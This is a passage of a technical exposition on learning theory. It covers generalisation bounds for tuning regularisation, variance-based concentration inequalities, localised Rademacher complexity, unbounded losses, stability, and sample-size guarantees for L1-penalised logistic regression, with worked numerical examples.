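Logistic regression has no closed-form expression for the weights as a function of λ. Balcan and colleagues (2023) therefore approximate the weights by a piecewise linear function of λ with K = (λ_max − λ_min)/s pieces, where s is a small step size. The approximation error is of order s². For either an L1 or a squared penalty, they bound the pseudo-dimension of the approximate validation losses by order n² + log(1/s), where n is the maximum number of examples in a task. This was the first guarantee for the problem, but it gets worse as the tasks get larger.

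Goyal, Rongali and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates*, improve the bound to order log(m/s), where m is the number of validation examples in a task. They count how often the validation loss crosses a threshold as λ varies. On each piece of the path, the score θ·x of every validation example is linear in λ. The logistic loss is convex in the score, so the total loss is convex in λ and crosses any threshold at most twice on that piece. If the path is continuous, the loss crosses the threshold at most 2K times over all K pieces.

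For T tasks, the crossings divide the range of λ into at most 2KT + 1 intervals, and within each interval every loss stays on the same side of its threshold. Pseudo-shattering therefore requires 2ᵀ ≤ 2KT + 1. With λ between 0.01 and 1 and s = 0.001, K is 990 and T can be at most 14. Goyal and colleagues allow mK pieces instead of K, which raises the limit to 25 for m = 1,000. The factor m is unnecessary because all the validation examples share the breakpoints of the path. For comparison, n² is a million for tasks with 1,000 examples.

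With a pseudo-dimension of 14 and the same loss range, ε and δ as for the ElasticNet, Pollard's theorem requires about 300,000 tasks. This is fewer than for the ElasticNet because the approximate path has only K pieces, whereas the number of pieces in an exact lasso path can be exponential in d. The approximation adds an error of order s² to ε.

Far fewer tasks can be enough in practice. Goyal and colleagues tested a method that adds noise to gradient descent and averages the predictions of the later steps. They learned its penalty and step size from 50 synthetic tasks with ten features, and evaluated it on 200 others. When the true weights came from a Gaussian distribution, the method performed as well with the learned penalty as with the ideal one, even with one training example per task. Gradient descent without a penalty needed about 15 training examples per task to match this performance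 for linear regression and about 100 for logistic regression.

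## Faster rates and unbounded losses

The basic proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the loss but not on its variance. Inequalities that use the variance, applied only to functions close to the best one, can improve the rate from about 1/√n to about 1/n. The proof also assumes a bounded loss, but the logistic and absolute losses are unbounded when the weights or the labels are unbounded. Every known extension to unbounded losses replaces boundedness with some other assumption.

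### Inequalities that use the variance

Bernstein's inequality dates from the 1920s. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent draws of a variable Z with variance σ², whose values lie in an interval of length b. For every x > 0, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ,

E Z − (1/n) Σᵢ Zᵢ ≤ √(2σ²x/n) + bx/(3n).

The proof differs from that of Hoeffding's inequality only in how it bounds E exp(sC) for the centred variable C. In its power series, the first-order term is zero and the second-order term is s²σ²/2. Since |C| ≤ b, each later term has a bound at most sb/3 times the previous one. For 0 < sb < 3, summing these bounds gives log E exp(sC) ≤ s²σ²/(2(1 − sb/3)). The corresponding bound in Hoeffding's proof is s²b²/8.

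For a classifier with an error rate of 5 per cent, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Bernstein's inequality gives a deviation of 0.0060, compared with 0.014 from Hoeffding's. The gain is larger when the variance is close to zero, because the term that does not depend on the variance is of order 1/n. A classifier with error rate R makes no errors on n examples with probability (1 − R)ⁿ ≤ exp(−nR). By a union bound over a million classifiers, with probability at least 95 per cent, every classifier that makes no errors on 10,000 examples has an error rate of at most log(10⁶/0.05)/10,000 = 0.0017. The same union bound with Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.030.

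Michel Talagrand extended Bernstein's inequality to whole classes in the 1990s, and Olivier Bousquet later sharpened the constants. Let V be the supremum of R(g) − R̂(g) over a class whose members have variance at most σ² and values in an interval of length b. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ,

V ≤ E V + √(2x(σ² + 2b E V)/n) + bx/(3n).

McDiarmid's inequality has b√(x/(2n)) in place of the last two terms of Talagrand's. For n = 10,000, b = 1, x = 3 and E V = 0.005, McDiarmid's term is 0.0122. Talagrand's two terms add up to 0.0036 if σ² = 0.01, but to slightly more than McDiarmid's term if σ² has its largest possible value, ¼. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson point out in *Local Rademacher Complexities* (2004) that Talagrand's inequality is therefore of no use for the full class. It helps when applied to a subset with small variance.

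### The variance condition

The right variable to study is the excess loss h = ℓ(y, f(x)) − ℓ(y, f\*(x)), where f\* has the lowest risk in the class. The mean of h is the excess risk of f. For the empirical risk minimiser, the sample average of h is at most zero, so the excess risk is at most the mean of h minus its sample average.

Suppose that for some constant B, every f in the class satisfies

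E h² ≤ B [R(f) − R(f\*)].

A function with excess risk u then has an excess loss with variance at most Bu, so the empirical mean of that loss deviates from u by an amount of order √(Bu/n). If the learned function has excess risk u, then u is at most of order √(Bu/n), and hence at most of order B/n.

The squared loss satisfies the condition on a convex class with predictions and labels in [0, 1]. The excess loss is h = (f − f\*)² + 2(f − f\*)(f\* − y). The second term has a non-negative mean, because otherwise a small step from f\* towards f would lower the risk, so E(f − f\*)² is at most the excess risk. The loss has Lipschitz constant 2, which gives h² ≤ 4(f − f\*)², so the condition holds with B = 4.

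For other curved losses, Balázs, Szepesvári and György (2018), in *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization*, compare f\* with the midpoint of f and f\*. If the second derivative of the loss is at least η, the midpoint's risk is at least (η/8) E(f − f\*)² below the average of R(f) and R(f\*). If the class is convex, it contains the midpoint, so the midpoint's risk is at least R(f\*). Combining these bounds gives E(f − f\*)² ≤ (4/η)[R(f) − R(f\*)].

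The logistic loss has little curvature when the score θ·x is far from 0. Widening the range of θ·x from [−1, 1] to [−5, 5] lowers η from 0.197 to 0.0066 and raises B from about 20 to about 600. Balázs and colleagues instead measure curvature with respect to the predicted probability. That curvature is at least 1, but the Lipschitz constant is large when the probability is near 0 or 1, so B is about 88,000 for θ·x in [−5, 5].

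The condition can fail when the class is not convex. Let the label be 1 with probability ½ + κ and −1 otherwise, and let the class contain only the constants 1 and −1. The squared losses of the two constants always differ by 4, so E h² = 16 for the worse one, but its excess risk is 8κ. If κ = 1/√n, empirical risk minimisation picks the worse constant with a probability that does not tend to zero as n grows, and the excess risk is then 8/√n. Adding all the constants in between restores the condition.

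If E h² is at most B·(excess risk)^β, for β between 0 and 1, the rate for classes of finite VC dimension is n^(−1/(2−β)) up to logarithmic factors. The rate improves from n^(−1/2) at β = 0 to n^(−2/3) at β = ½ and 1/n at β = 1.

One can also avoid the condition by accepting a weaker comparison. For any loss in [0, 1], the mean of ℓ² is at most the mean of ℓ. This suffices for a bound of the form

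R(f̂) ≤ (1 + 3s) R(f\*) + C/(sn), for 0 < s < ½,

which Lecué and Mendelson (2012), in *General Nonexact Oracle Inequalities for Classes with a Subexponential Envelope*, call a nonexact oracle inequality. The last term is of order 1/n for a fixed s, but the bound exceeds R(f\*) by 3sR(f\*) however large n is. Letting s shrink with n to remove this excess gives a rate of order √(C R(f\*)/n), which is slow again unless the best risk is close to zero.

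### Localisation

The argument that u is at most √(Bu/n) treats the learned function as fixed in advance. To make it rigorous, we need a uniform bound over all functions with excess risk of about u. *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization* (Koltchinskii, 2006) explains this as an iteration. A uniform bound over the whole class shows that f̂ has excess risk at most u₁, so f̂ belongs to the smaller class of functions with this property. A uniform bound over that class, whose variance is smaller, gives u₂, and so on. The limit is a fixed point, where the uniform bound over functions with excess risk at most u equals u.

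The local Rademacher complexity Rad(r) is the expected Rademacher complexity of the excess losses h with E h² ≤ r. Let ψ(r) be a nondecreasing upper bound on B·Rad(r) for which ψ(r)/√r never increases with r. Then ψ(r) = r has exactly one positive solution, r\*. Bartlett and colleagues show that, starting above r\*, each application of ψ reduces the ratio of the current value to r\* to at most its square root. If we start at 1,000 times r\*, five applications bring us within about 24 per cent of r\*.

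Their theorem avoids the iteration by rescaling. It shrinks every excess loss with E h² > r until its mean square is at most r, and applies Talagrand's inequality once to the rescaled class. The scaled-down copies belong to the star hull, which consists of all functions αh with α between 0 and 1. If ψ bounds the local complexity of the star hull, then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ the empirical risk minimiser satisfies

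R(f̂) − R(f\*) ≤ 6r\*/B + (22 + 5B)x/n

for losses in [0, 1]. Without the star hull, the constant 6 becomes 704.

Localisation does not help if several very different functions attain the lowest risk, because the set of nearly optimal functions then does not shrink around a single function. Koltchinskii notes that the bound is no longer tight in this case.

### The fixed point for finite pseudo-dimension

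Let H be an upper bound, valid for every sample, on the metric entropy of the star hull at scale 1/(2n) in the distance d₂. In *Local Rademacher Complexity Bounds based on Covering Numbers*, Lei, Ding and Bi (2015) bound the local complexity with a single cover, as follows.

1. Replacing each function in the local set by a representative within 1/n changes its signed average by at most 1/n.
2. Massart's lemma bounds the representatives' contribution by √(2Hr̂/n), where r̂ is the largest mean square, on the sample, of any function in the local set.
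3. The local set limits the true mean square to r, not the sample mean square. By symmetrisation, the expected value of r̂ is at most r + 4 Rad(r), since squaring has Lipschitz constant 2 on [−1, 1].

Together these steps give

Rad(r) ≤ 1/n + √(2H(r + 4 Rad(r))/n).

The unknown appears on both sides, and solving the quadratic inequality gives

Rad(r) ≤ √(2Hr/n) + (8H + 2)/n.

We can therefore take ψ(r) to be B times the right-hand side. At the fixed point,

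r\* = B√(2Hr\*/n) + B(8H + 2)/n.

The first term on the right is at most r\*/2 + B²H/n, so

r\* ≤ (2B²H + 16BH + 4B)/n.

It remains to bound H. For the squared loss with predictions and labels in [0, 1], d₂² ≤ d₁ for the predictions, and Haussler's later bound gives

H ≤ v log(128en²) + log(8n) + log(e(v + 1)).

So H is of order v log n, and the excess risk is of order (v log n)/n. Pollard's theorem gives an excess risk of order √(v log n/n) for the same class.

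For the class of linear functions on ten features with values in [0, 1], for example, v = 10 and B = 4. The number of examples needed at δ = 0.05 is as follows.

| Excess risk | Pollard's theorem | Localised bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 103,000 | 151,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 million | 490,000 |
| 0.01 | 136 million | 5.6 million |

The localised bound has larger constants, so at low accuracy it requires more examples than Pollard's theorem. Each tenfold gain in accuracy multiplies the number of examples required by slightly more than ten under the localised bound and by more than a hundred under Pollard's theorem.

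For richer classes the gain is smaller. Under the entropy condition log N₂(η) ≤ c η^(−p) with p < 2, the fixed point is of order n^(−2/(2+p)), or n^(−2/3) when p = 1, whereas chaining alone gives n^(−1/2). For p = 2, the exponent in Maurey's bound for the L1 ball, the two rates agree up to logarithmic factors.

A ball in a kernel space can do much better than p = 2 suggests if the kernel matrix has rapidly shrinking eigenvalues. Let λ̂₁ ≥ λ̂₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n. For a curved loss on the unit ball, Bartlett and colleagues bound the fixed point by a constant times the smallest value, over h, of

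h/n + √((1/n) Σ λ̂ᵢ), with the sum over i > h.

Taking h = 0 gives the usual rate of 1/√n. If λ̂ᵢ = 2⁻ⁱ and n = 10,000, this choice gives 0.01, while h = 10 gives 0.0013. The formula uses only the sample, so one could use it to compare kernels.

### What a convex penalty contributes

If the penalty Ω is convex, its balls {f : Ω(f) ≤ r} are convex, so the midpoint argument applies to each. If it is strongly convex, as the squared norm λ‖f‖² is, it can provide the variance condition even when the loss has no curvature.

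Let J(f) = R(f) + λ‖f‖² be the penalised risk and f_λ its minimiser. For a convex loss,

J(f) − J(f_λ) ≥ λ‖f − f_λ‖².

If the loss has Lipschitz constant 1 and k(x, x) ≤ 1, then the losses of f and f_λ differ by at most ‖f − f_λ‖ on every example. The mean square of this difference is therefore at most 1/λ times the excess penalised risk, which is the variance condition with B = 1/λ. This bound holds for the tube loss of support vector regression, even though that loss is piecewise linear.

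Functions with excess penalised risk u lie within √(u/λ) of f_λ, and their expected uniform deviation is at most 2√(u/(λn)). Setting this bound equal to u gives the fixed point u = 4/(λn), which is 0.04 for λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000. The failure probability adds a term of the same order.

This fast rate is relative to f_λ, not to the best function without a penalty. For a fixed comparison function, the bound has the same form as the oracle inequality for the squared penalty, so the best λ is again of order 1/√n. A rate faster than 1/√n requires a variance condition whose constant does not grow as λ shrinks, whether from curvature in the loss or another source.

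### The cost of the radius

In Pollard's theorem, the range of the logistic loss and the covering number of an L1 ball of radius r each contribute a factor of r² to the required sample size. With 1,000 features in [−1, 1], the required sample size rises from 9.7 million/ε⁴ at r = 5 to 156 million/ε⁴ at r = 10. In the direct bound for norm balls, the radius multiplies both the Rademacher complexity and the term from McDiarmid's inequality. If the labels or features are normally distributed, the loss has infinite range and none of these bounds applies.

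The simplest repair is to clip the predictions. If the labels lie in [−M, M], replacing any prediction outside this interval by the nearer endpoint never increases the absolute, squared or tube loss. The absolute and tube losses of the clipped function are at most 2M, whatever the norm of f. Clipping also cannot move two functions further apart, so the covering numbers do not increase. The learner can still minimise the usual objective, because

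R̂(clipped f̂) + λΩ(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + λΩ(f̂),

and the remaining steps of the oracle inequality apply as before. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel rely on clipping in their inequality for kernel methods. For the logistic loss, clipping the score at ±5 can increase the loss when the sign is correct, but by at most log(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.0067.

Clipping assumes bounded labels. For unbounded labels, Bartlett and colleagues say the usual approach is to truncate the labels at a threshold and bound the probability that any label exceeds it. All of 10,000 standard normal labels lie within ±5.1 with probability at least 95 per cent. Heavier tails require a higher threshold.

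### Light tails

Tail conditions can replace a bound on the range. A variable W is sub-Gaussian with scale s if E exp(W²/s²) ≤ 2, and subexponential with scale s if E exp(|W|/s) ≤ 2. A standard normal variable is sub-Gaussian with scale 1.63.

Balázs and colleagues extend chaining to such variables. For some ρ between 0 and 1, they bound ρ times the excess risk minus the empirical excess risk, uniformly over the class. For every function worse than f\*, this difference has a negative mean, which offsets its random fluctuations. The bound requires E exp((ρ E h − h)/s) ≤ 1 for some s > 0. Under this condition, a coarse cover with metric entropy H adds only sH/n to the bound, and chaining is needed only below that cover's scale. For a penalised learner, the bound also includes the penalty of the comparison function.

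For sub-Gaussian problems, the variance condition implies this moment condition up to a logarithmic factor. Some earlier results for unbounded functions required bounded kurtosis, the ratio of the fourth moment to the squared second moment. A centred feature that indicates a rare event violates this requirement, since an event with probability 0.001 gives a kurtosis of about 1,000. In the bound of Balázs and colleagues, the kurtosis appears only inside a logarithm, so a kurtosis of 1,000 contributes a factor of about 12. They construct a regression problem with such a feature and prove a rate of (log n)/n, where the best earlier rate was √(log n/n).

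For a Lipschitz loss without curvature, the proof considers only functions whose excess risk is at least a small threshold. These functions satisfy a variance condition with a constant that grows as the threshold falls. Balancing the threshold against this constant gives the slow rate √(H/n), up to logarithmic factors, without requiring the loss to be bounded.

These results still depend on the norm. For least squares with d sub-Gaussian features and slope at most L, the bound is of order d·max(Lρₓ, σ_y)²/n up to logarithmic factors, where ρₓ and σ_y are the scales of the features and labels. If the features vary in every direction, comparing with a constant predictor gives a tighter limit on the slope, and the effect of L fades once n is much larger than d.

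Lecué and Mendelson place the tail condition on the envelope, which is the largest loss of any function in the class at a given example. If the envelope is subexponential, a version of Talagrand's inequality holds with the range replaced by the typical size of the largest envelope value in the sample, which is at most of order log n times the envelope's scale. They apply this to least squares with a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖₁²/n, assuming that the label and the largest feature value of an example are sub-Gaussian. With high probability, the estimator's risk is at most (1 + 2s)R(θ) plus a term of order (1 + ‖θ‖₁²)/(s²n), up to logarithmic factors, for every θ.

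This fast rate does not require the near-orthogonality of features that sharper results for the lasso assume, but the bound compares risks only inexactly. If the noise variance is 1 and s = 0.01, it allows an excess of 0.02 however large n is. The envelope condition can also be restrictive. With 1,000 independent standard normal features, the envelope of the linear functions with coefficients in the Euclidean unit ball is the length of x, about 32. For the L1 unit ball, it is the largest absolute coordinate of x, which averages at most 3.9.

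### Convexity in place of a uniform bound

If the objective is convex, a bound on the loss near f\* can be enough. Van de Geer (2006) made this argument in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, a response to Koltchinskii's paper. Let θ\* minimise the risk, and let D be the distance from θ\* to the learned θ̂ in some norm. Suppose a local analysis, valid only near θ\*, shows that any nearby point that fits the sample at least as well as θ\* lies within t of θ\*.

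Let θ̃ be the point on the segment from θ\* to θ̂ at distance 2tD/(2t + D) from θ\*. This distance is below 2t, so θ̃ is close enough for the local analysis. By convexity, θ̃ fits the sample at least as well as θ\*, because θ̂ does. The local analysis therefore gives 2tD/(2t + D) ≤ t, which rearranges to D ≤ 2t. For example, if t = 0.1, a minimiser at distance 3 would put θ̃ at distance about 0.19, which contradicts the local bound of 0.1. The learned function is therefore also in the local region, even though we assumed no bound on its norm.

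The same step works with a convex penalty, since the penalised objective is still convex. For logistic regression with features in [−1, 1], the losses of θ and θ\* differ by at most ‖θ − θ\*‖₁, and so by at most 1 within L1 distance 1. The argument no longer depends on the range of the loss on the whole ball, but it does require that a small excess risk imply a small distance to θ\*, at least locally, and that the guaranteed t be at most half the radius of the local region.

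### Lipschitz losses and smooth distributions

For a Lipschitz loss on a ball of weights, the term that McDiarmid's inequality adds depends on the longest possible input, whereas the expected uniform deviation depends on the root mean square length. If a few inputs could be very long, this term can exceed the expected deviation. Nakakita (2025), in *Sharp Concentration of Uniform Generalization Errors in Binary Linear Classification*, replaces McDiarmid's inequality for losses such as the logistic and hinge.

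Nakakita assumes that the inputs, multiplied by their labels, satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality with constant K given the label. Any Lipschitz function of the data then has Gaussian tails. A normal distribution satisfies the inequality, with K equal to its largest variance in any direction. If the weights have Euclidean norm at most a, there is no intercept and the loss has Lipschitz constant 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the uniform deviation exceeds its expectation by at most a√(2K log(1/δ)/n).

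For 1,000 independent standard normal features, a = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.024. McDiarmid's inequality does not apply to normal features. If the features are ±1 instead, every input has length 31.6, and McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.39 for the logistic loss. The bound on the expected deviation is 0.63 in both cases, so Nakakita's result removes the radius from the term added to this bound, but not from the bound itself. A weaker assumption, the Poincaré inequality, gives exponential instead of Gaussian tails and covers many more distributions.

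### Algorithmic stability

Stability arguments use no covers. They ask how much the learned function changes when one training example changes, an approach that Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff developed in 2002. Take the squared penalty λ‖f‖², a convex loss with Lipschitz constant 1, and a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1. Let f̂ and f̂′ be the solutions for two samples that differ in one example. Each solution minimises its own strongly convex objective, so the other solution exceeds that minimum by at least λ‖f̂ − f̂′‖². Adding the two inequalities cancels everything except the losses on the two differing examples, which gives

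2λ‖f̂ − f̂′‖² ≤ (2/n)‖f̂ − f̂′‖.

Hence ‖f̂ − f̂′‖ ≤ 1/(λn), and no loss changes by more than this amount. Exchanging a training example for a new one then shows that the expected risk of f̂ exceeds its expected empirical risk by at most 1/(λn). Since f̂ minimises the penalised empirical risk,

E R(f̂) ≤ R(f) + λ‖f‖² + 1/(λn) for every f.

For λ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and ‖f‖ = 2, the bound exceeds R(f) by 0.05. The proof assumes that the loss is Lipschitz and has a finite mean, but the loss can be unbounded, so the proof covers support vector regression with unbounded labels.

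The guarantee holds on average over samples. The simplest high-probability version applies McDiarmid's inequality to R(f̂) − R̂(f̂), which reintroduces the range of the loss and adds at least 2.4 to the bound in this example at δ = 0.05. The argument also requires strong convexity, which the L1 penalty lacks, so it does not cover L1-penalised logistic regression.

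## L1-penalised logistic regression

The number of examples that L1-penalised logistic regression needs grows only like log d, where d is the number of features, if a few of the features are enough for good predictions. Ng proved this in 2004 by combining Pollard's theorem with Zhang's covers. For 1,000 features, that proof requires trillions of examples, whereas a bound based on Rademacher complexity requires about 200,000. Learners that penalise the Euclidean norm can need a number of examples proportional to d on the same problems. Under further assumptions, the excess risk of the L1-penalised learner falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of examples.

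### Ng's theorem

Let the features lie in [−1, 1], with one feature always equal to 1 so that the intercept is an ordinary weight. Suppose some weight vector θ\* has at most r non-zero weights, none larger than K in absolute value, where K ≥ 1. The learner holds out a fixed fraction of the sample and uses the rest to minimise the logistic loss subject to ‖θ‖₁ ≤ B, for each B = 0, 1, 2, 4, …, C. It then keeps the fit with the lowest held-out logistic loss.

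Ng's theorem states that if C ≥ rK and n is at least log d times a polynomial in r, K, C, 1/ε and log(1/δ), then R(θ̂) ≤ R(θ\*) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The labels can have any distribution given the inputs, so θ\* need not be the true model. If no sparse vector predicts well, the theorem still holds, but the guarantee is weak because R(θ\*) is large.

The proof follows a single value of B through these steps:

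1. The norm ‖θ\*‖₁ is at most rK. Let B be the smallest value on the list that is at least rK. Since the values double, B is at most 2rK.
2. By Zhang's bound, the linear functions with ‖θ‖₁ ≤ B have a cover at scale η with at most (2d + 1)ᵏ members, where k = ⌈B²/η²⌉.
3. The logistic loss has Lipschitz constant 1, so the losses have a cover of the same size. No loss exceeds B + 1, because log(1 + eᵗ) ≤ |t| + 1.
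4. Pollard's theorem uses the cover at scale ε/8. The probability that the uniform deviation exceeds ε is therefore at most 8(2d + 1)ᵏ exp(−nε²/(512(B + 1)²)), with k = ⌈64B²/ε²⌉. Here n counts only the examples used for fitting.
5. By the 2ε lemma, the fit with this B has a risk of at most R(θ\*) + 2ε.
6. Hold-out selection adds at most another ε. Replacing ε by ε/3 and δ by δ/2 throughout gives the theorem.

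The number of features appears only in the base of the power (2d + 1)ᵏ. Solving for n turns this power into k log(2d + 1), which gives the factor log d. The corresponding line in Ng's paper has 2 to the power 64B²/ε² + 1, multiplied by 2d + 1. This is probably a misprint, because in Zhang's bound the whole of 2d + 1 is raised to the power, but the theorem holds either way.

Ng treats the hold-out step as standard and omits the details. The number of held-out examples needed does not depend on d, but it grows like C² because the loss of the largest fit can range over an interval of length C. With C = 8, there are five candidates, and keeping the selection error below 0.033 (a third of ε = 0.1) with a failure probability of 0.025 takes about 690,000 held-out examples. Ng notes that letting C depend on the sample size removes C from the theorem.

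### The bound in numbers

Take B = 5, d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Setting the probability in step 4 equal to δ gives

n = (512 · 6²/ε²) [(64 · 5²/ε²) log 2001 + log(8/δ)].

The first factor is 1.84 million and the bracketed factor is 1.22 million, so the sample size n is about 2.2 × 10¹². Both factors grow like 1/ε² and, for large B, like B², so n scales as B⁴/ε⁴.

That figure is for a uniform deviation of 0.1. To guarantee an excess risk of 0.1, the theorem needs a deviation of 0.033, which multiplies the sample size by 81. The list of radii also doesn't include 5, so a target with rK = 5 gets B = 8, which multiplies the sample size by another 5.8. The full guarantee requires about 10¹⁵ training examples.

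The Rademacher bound of Kakade and colleagues avoids covers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of every θ in the ball exceeds its empirical risk by at most

2B √(2 log(2d)/n) + B √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Setting this equal to 0.1 gives n ≈ 203,000. Bounding the deviation in both directions, as Pollard's theorem does, raises n to 210,000. The sample size now scales as B²/ε².

The table compares how many examples different arguments require for a uniform deviation of 0.1, with B = 5 and δ = 0.05.

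| Argument | 1,000 features | 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Pollard's theorem, constants as in step 4 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 4.3 × 10¹² |
| Pollard's theorem, centred loss and constant 128 | 9.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| The same, with the volume bound for the cover | 5.4 × 10⁸ | 5.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Rademacher complexity of the L1 ball | 210,000 | 370,000 |
| Rademacher complexity of the Euclidean ball | 28 million | 28 billion |

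At 1,000 features, the older volume bound gives a much smaller sample size than Zhang's bound, even though the volume bound grows in proportion to d and Zhang's grows only logarithmically. Pollard's theorem needs a cover at the fine scale ε/8 = 0.0125, where Zhang's bound is weakest. In this example, Zhang's bound is smaller only above about 320,000 features. The proof shows how the sample size grows with d, but its numbers are of no use for planning an experiment.

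The last row of the table is for an L2 constraint of the same radius. Inputs with coordinates in [−1, 1] can have Euclidean length √d, so the bound on the sample size is proportional to d. This is only an upper bound, and showing that the L2 learner needs that many examples would require a lower bound.

### Why rotation matters

A learner is rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input together leaves its prediction unchanged. L2-penalised logistic regression has this property because rotating θ and x together changes neither θ·x nor ‖θ‖₂. Ng's other examples include the perceptron, support vector machines with the usual kernels, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from a spherically symmetric starting distribution. Rotation can change the L1 norm. Turning the vector (1, 0) through 45 degrees raises its L1 norm from 1 to 1.41, so an L1 penalty favours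 directions along the axes.

Ng proved that for every rotationally invariant learner, and for ε below 1/8 and δ below 1/100, there is a problem on which the learner needs at least order d/ε examples to reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Only the first feature is relevant in this problem, and the label is 1 exactly when that feature is above some threshold.

The proof uses the standard result that linear classifiers have VC dimension d + 1, so for any learner there are an input distribution and a linear classifier that the learner cannot learn with fewer than order d/ε examples. Rotating the inputs so that this classifier's weight vector lies along the first axis makes the label depend only on the first feature. The learner makes the same predictions as before the rotation, so it needs just as many examples.

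Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2012), in *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning*, object that this argument assumes a learner unaffected by the scale of the inputs, and so applies only to linear learning without a penalty. For example, if the hard inputs are the d unit vectors along the axes, a classifier of length 1 that separates them with equal margins has weights ±1/√d. After the rotation, the relevant feature is ±1/√d, or about ±0.03 for d = 1,000. The L1 learner then also needs a weight of order √d to predict with confidence, and its advantage disappears from the bounds. Multiplying the inputs by √d would fix this, but it would also change what a penalised learner does.

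One choice of inputs gives a gap for the penalised learners themselves. When d is a power of 2, there is a d × d Hadamard matrix (a matrix with entries ±1 and mutually orthogonal columns) whose first row is all ones. Let the inputs be its columns, all equally likely, and let the label be 1 when the second feature is +1. The L2-penalised solution is a weighted sum of the training inputs, which are orthogonal to every input outside the sample. Its score on those inputs is therefore zero, and it predicts a probability of exactly one half for them, whatever λ is.

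With d = 2²⁰ features (about a million) and n = 500,000, more than half of the inputs lie outside the sample, so the logistic risk of the L2 solution is at least 0.36. A predictor with a weight of 5 on the second feature and zero on the others has a risk of 0.0067. By the Rademacher bound, the L1-constrained learner with B = 5 has a risk of at most 0.11 with probability at least 95 per cent.

Sabato and colleagues prove a lower bound for a whole family of distributions, not just one hard case. Their learner chooses weights of Euclidean norm at most 1 that minimise the number of training examples with a margin of γ or less. They define the margin-adapted dimension k_γ as the smallest k such that, after removing some k directions, the rest of the input has a mean squared length of at most kγ². For independent features with light tails, the number of examples needed to guarantee a low error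 for every such learner is at least of order k_γ and, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order k_γ/ε². With 1,000 independent features equal to ±1 and γ = 1, k_γ is 500, even if a single feature determines the label.

Independence matters for this result. Sabato and colleagues construct two distributions with the same variances and correlations. Learning under the first takes on the order of d examples. Under the second, the irrelevant features are all zero together half of the time. One such example is enough to identify the relevant feature, so five examples suffice at δ = 0.05.

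The L1 penalty is worse than the L2 penalty when many features matter about equally. If all d weights are ±1/√d, the L2 norm is 1 but the L1 norm is √d. For features in [−1, 1], the main term of the L1 bound is √(2 log(2d)) times that of the L2 bound. With 1,000 features this factor is 3.9, so the L1 bound requires about 15 times as many examples to give the same guarantee.

### Ng's experiment

Ng compared the two penalties on synthetic data with 100 or 200 training examples and up to 1,000 features. The inputs were normally distributed and the labels followed a logistic model. In one version, a single feature had a weight of 10 and the rest had no effect. In another, only three features had an effect, with equal weights, and in a third the weights halved from each feature to the next. Ng scaled the weights so that the lowest possible error rate was the same in all three. In each experiment,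 Ng used 30 per cent of the data to choose the penalty strength and averaged the results over at least 100 trials.

With one relevant feature and 100 examples, adding irrelevant features barely affected the L1 learner, while the L2 learner's error rate rose towards one half. The L1 learner was also clearly better in the other two versions when the number of features was large. Tuning the penalty on the test data gave very similar results, so a poor choice of penalty weight does not explain the difference.

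The L2 learner fails largely because its weight vector is a linear combination of the 70 inputs left for fitting. In 1,000 dimensions, projecting the relevant axis onto the span of 70 random inputs preserves on average only 7 per cent of its squared length. Even the vector in the span closest to that axis is therefore about 75 degrees away from it, and its predictions disagree with the sign of the relevant feature on about 41 per cent of new inputs.

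The theorem assumes bounded features, so it does not cover the experiment. The bounds are also conservative. For features in [−1, 1] and B = 10, the Rademacher bound on the uniform deviation at n = 70 is 10.9, although always predicting a probability of one half has a risk of only 0.69. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 840,000 examples.

### The guarantee for the penalised form

Ng's proof uses the constrained form and requires a search over B. With the penalty λ‖θ‖₁, the oracle inequality makes this search unnecessary if λ is at least C/√n, where C is the constant in the deviation bound C‖θ‖₁/√n. For the L1 norm, C is of order √(log d), so λ is of order √((log d)/n).

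For 1,000 features and δ = 0.05, the earlier calculation with a finite sequence of balls gives C of about 10.8. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the fixed comparison function, we get

R(θ̂) ≤ R(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁ + ‖θ‖₁ √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), with λ = 10.8/√n,

apart from a negligible constant. For ‖θ‖₁ = 5, the excess falls to 0.1 at about 370,000 examples, where λ is 0.018. The constrained learner with B = 5 reaches the same guarantee at about 276,000 examples, but someone has to tell it the right radius. In terms of r and K, the sample size for the penalised form is of order (rK)² (log d)/ε², whereas the proof with covers gives (rK)⁴ (log d)/ε⁴.

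*An l1-Oracle Inequality for the Lasso* (2010) similarly treats the lasso, which uses the squared loss, as penalised model selection over a countable collection of L1 balls. It shows that with λ of order √(log d) times the noise level, the lasso does almost as well as it would without noise.

### Faster rates for sparse targets

The bounds so far depend on the norm of θ\*, not on how many of its weights are non-zero. A rate of (s log d)/n, where s is the number of non-zero weights, needs a different argument. This was still a research problem for general losses in 2006, when *Rejoinder* (Koltchinskii, 2006) called the sparsity of L1-penalised solutions with general convex losses a challenge. Koltchinskii's own results replaced the L1 norm with a p-norm with p = 1 + 1/log d, which is strictly convex but within a constant factor of the L1 norm.

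The main idea is easiest to see for fixed inputs. The deviation R̂(θ) − R(θ) is then −θ·z, where z is the average of the inputs weighted by the label noise. Let θ\* minimise R, let S be the set of its s non-zero weights, and let Δ = θ̂ − θ\*. Write Δ_S for the part of Δ on S and Δ_N for the rest. If λ is at least twice the largest absolute coordinate of z, then

R(θ̂) − R(θ\*) ≤ Δ·z + λ(‖θ\*‖₁ − ‖θ̂‖₁) ≤ (3λ/2)‖Δ_S‖₁ − (λ/2)‖Δ_N‖₁.

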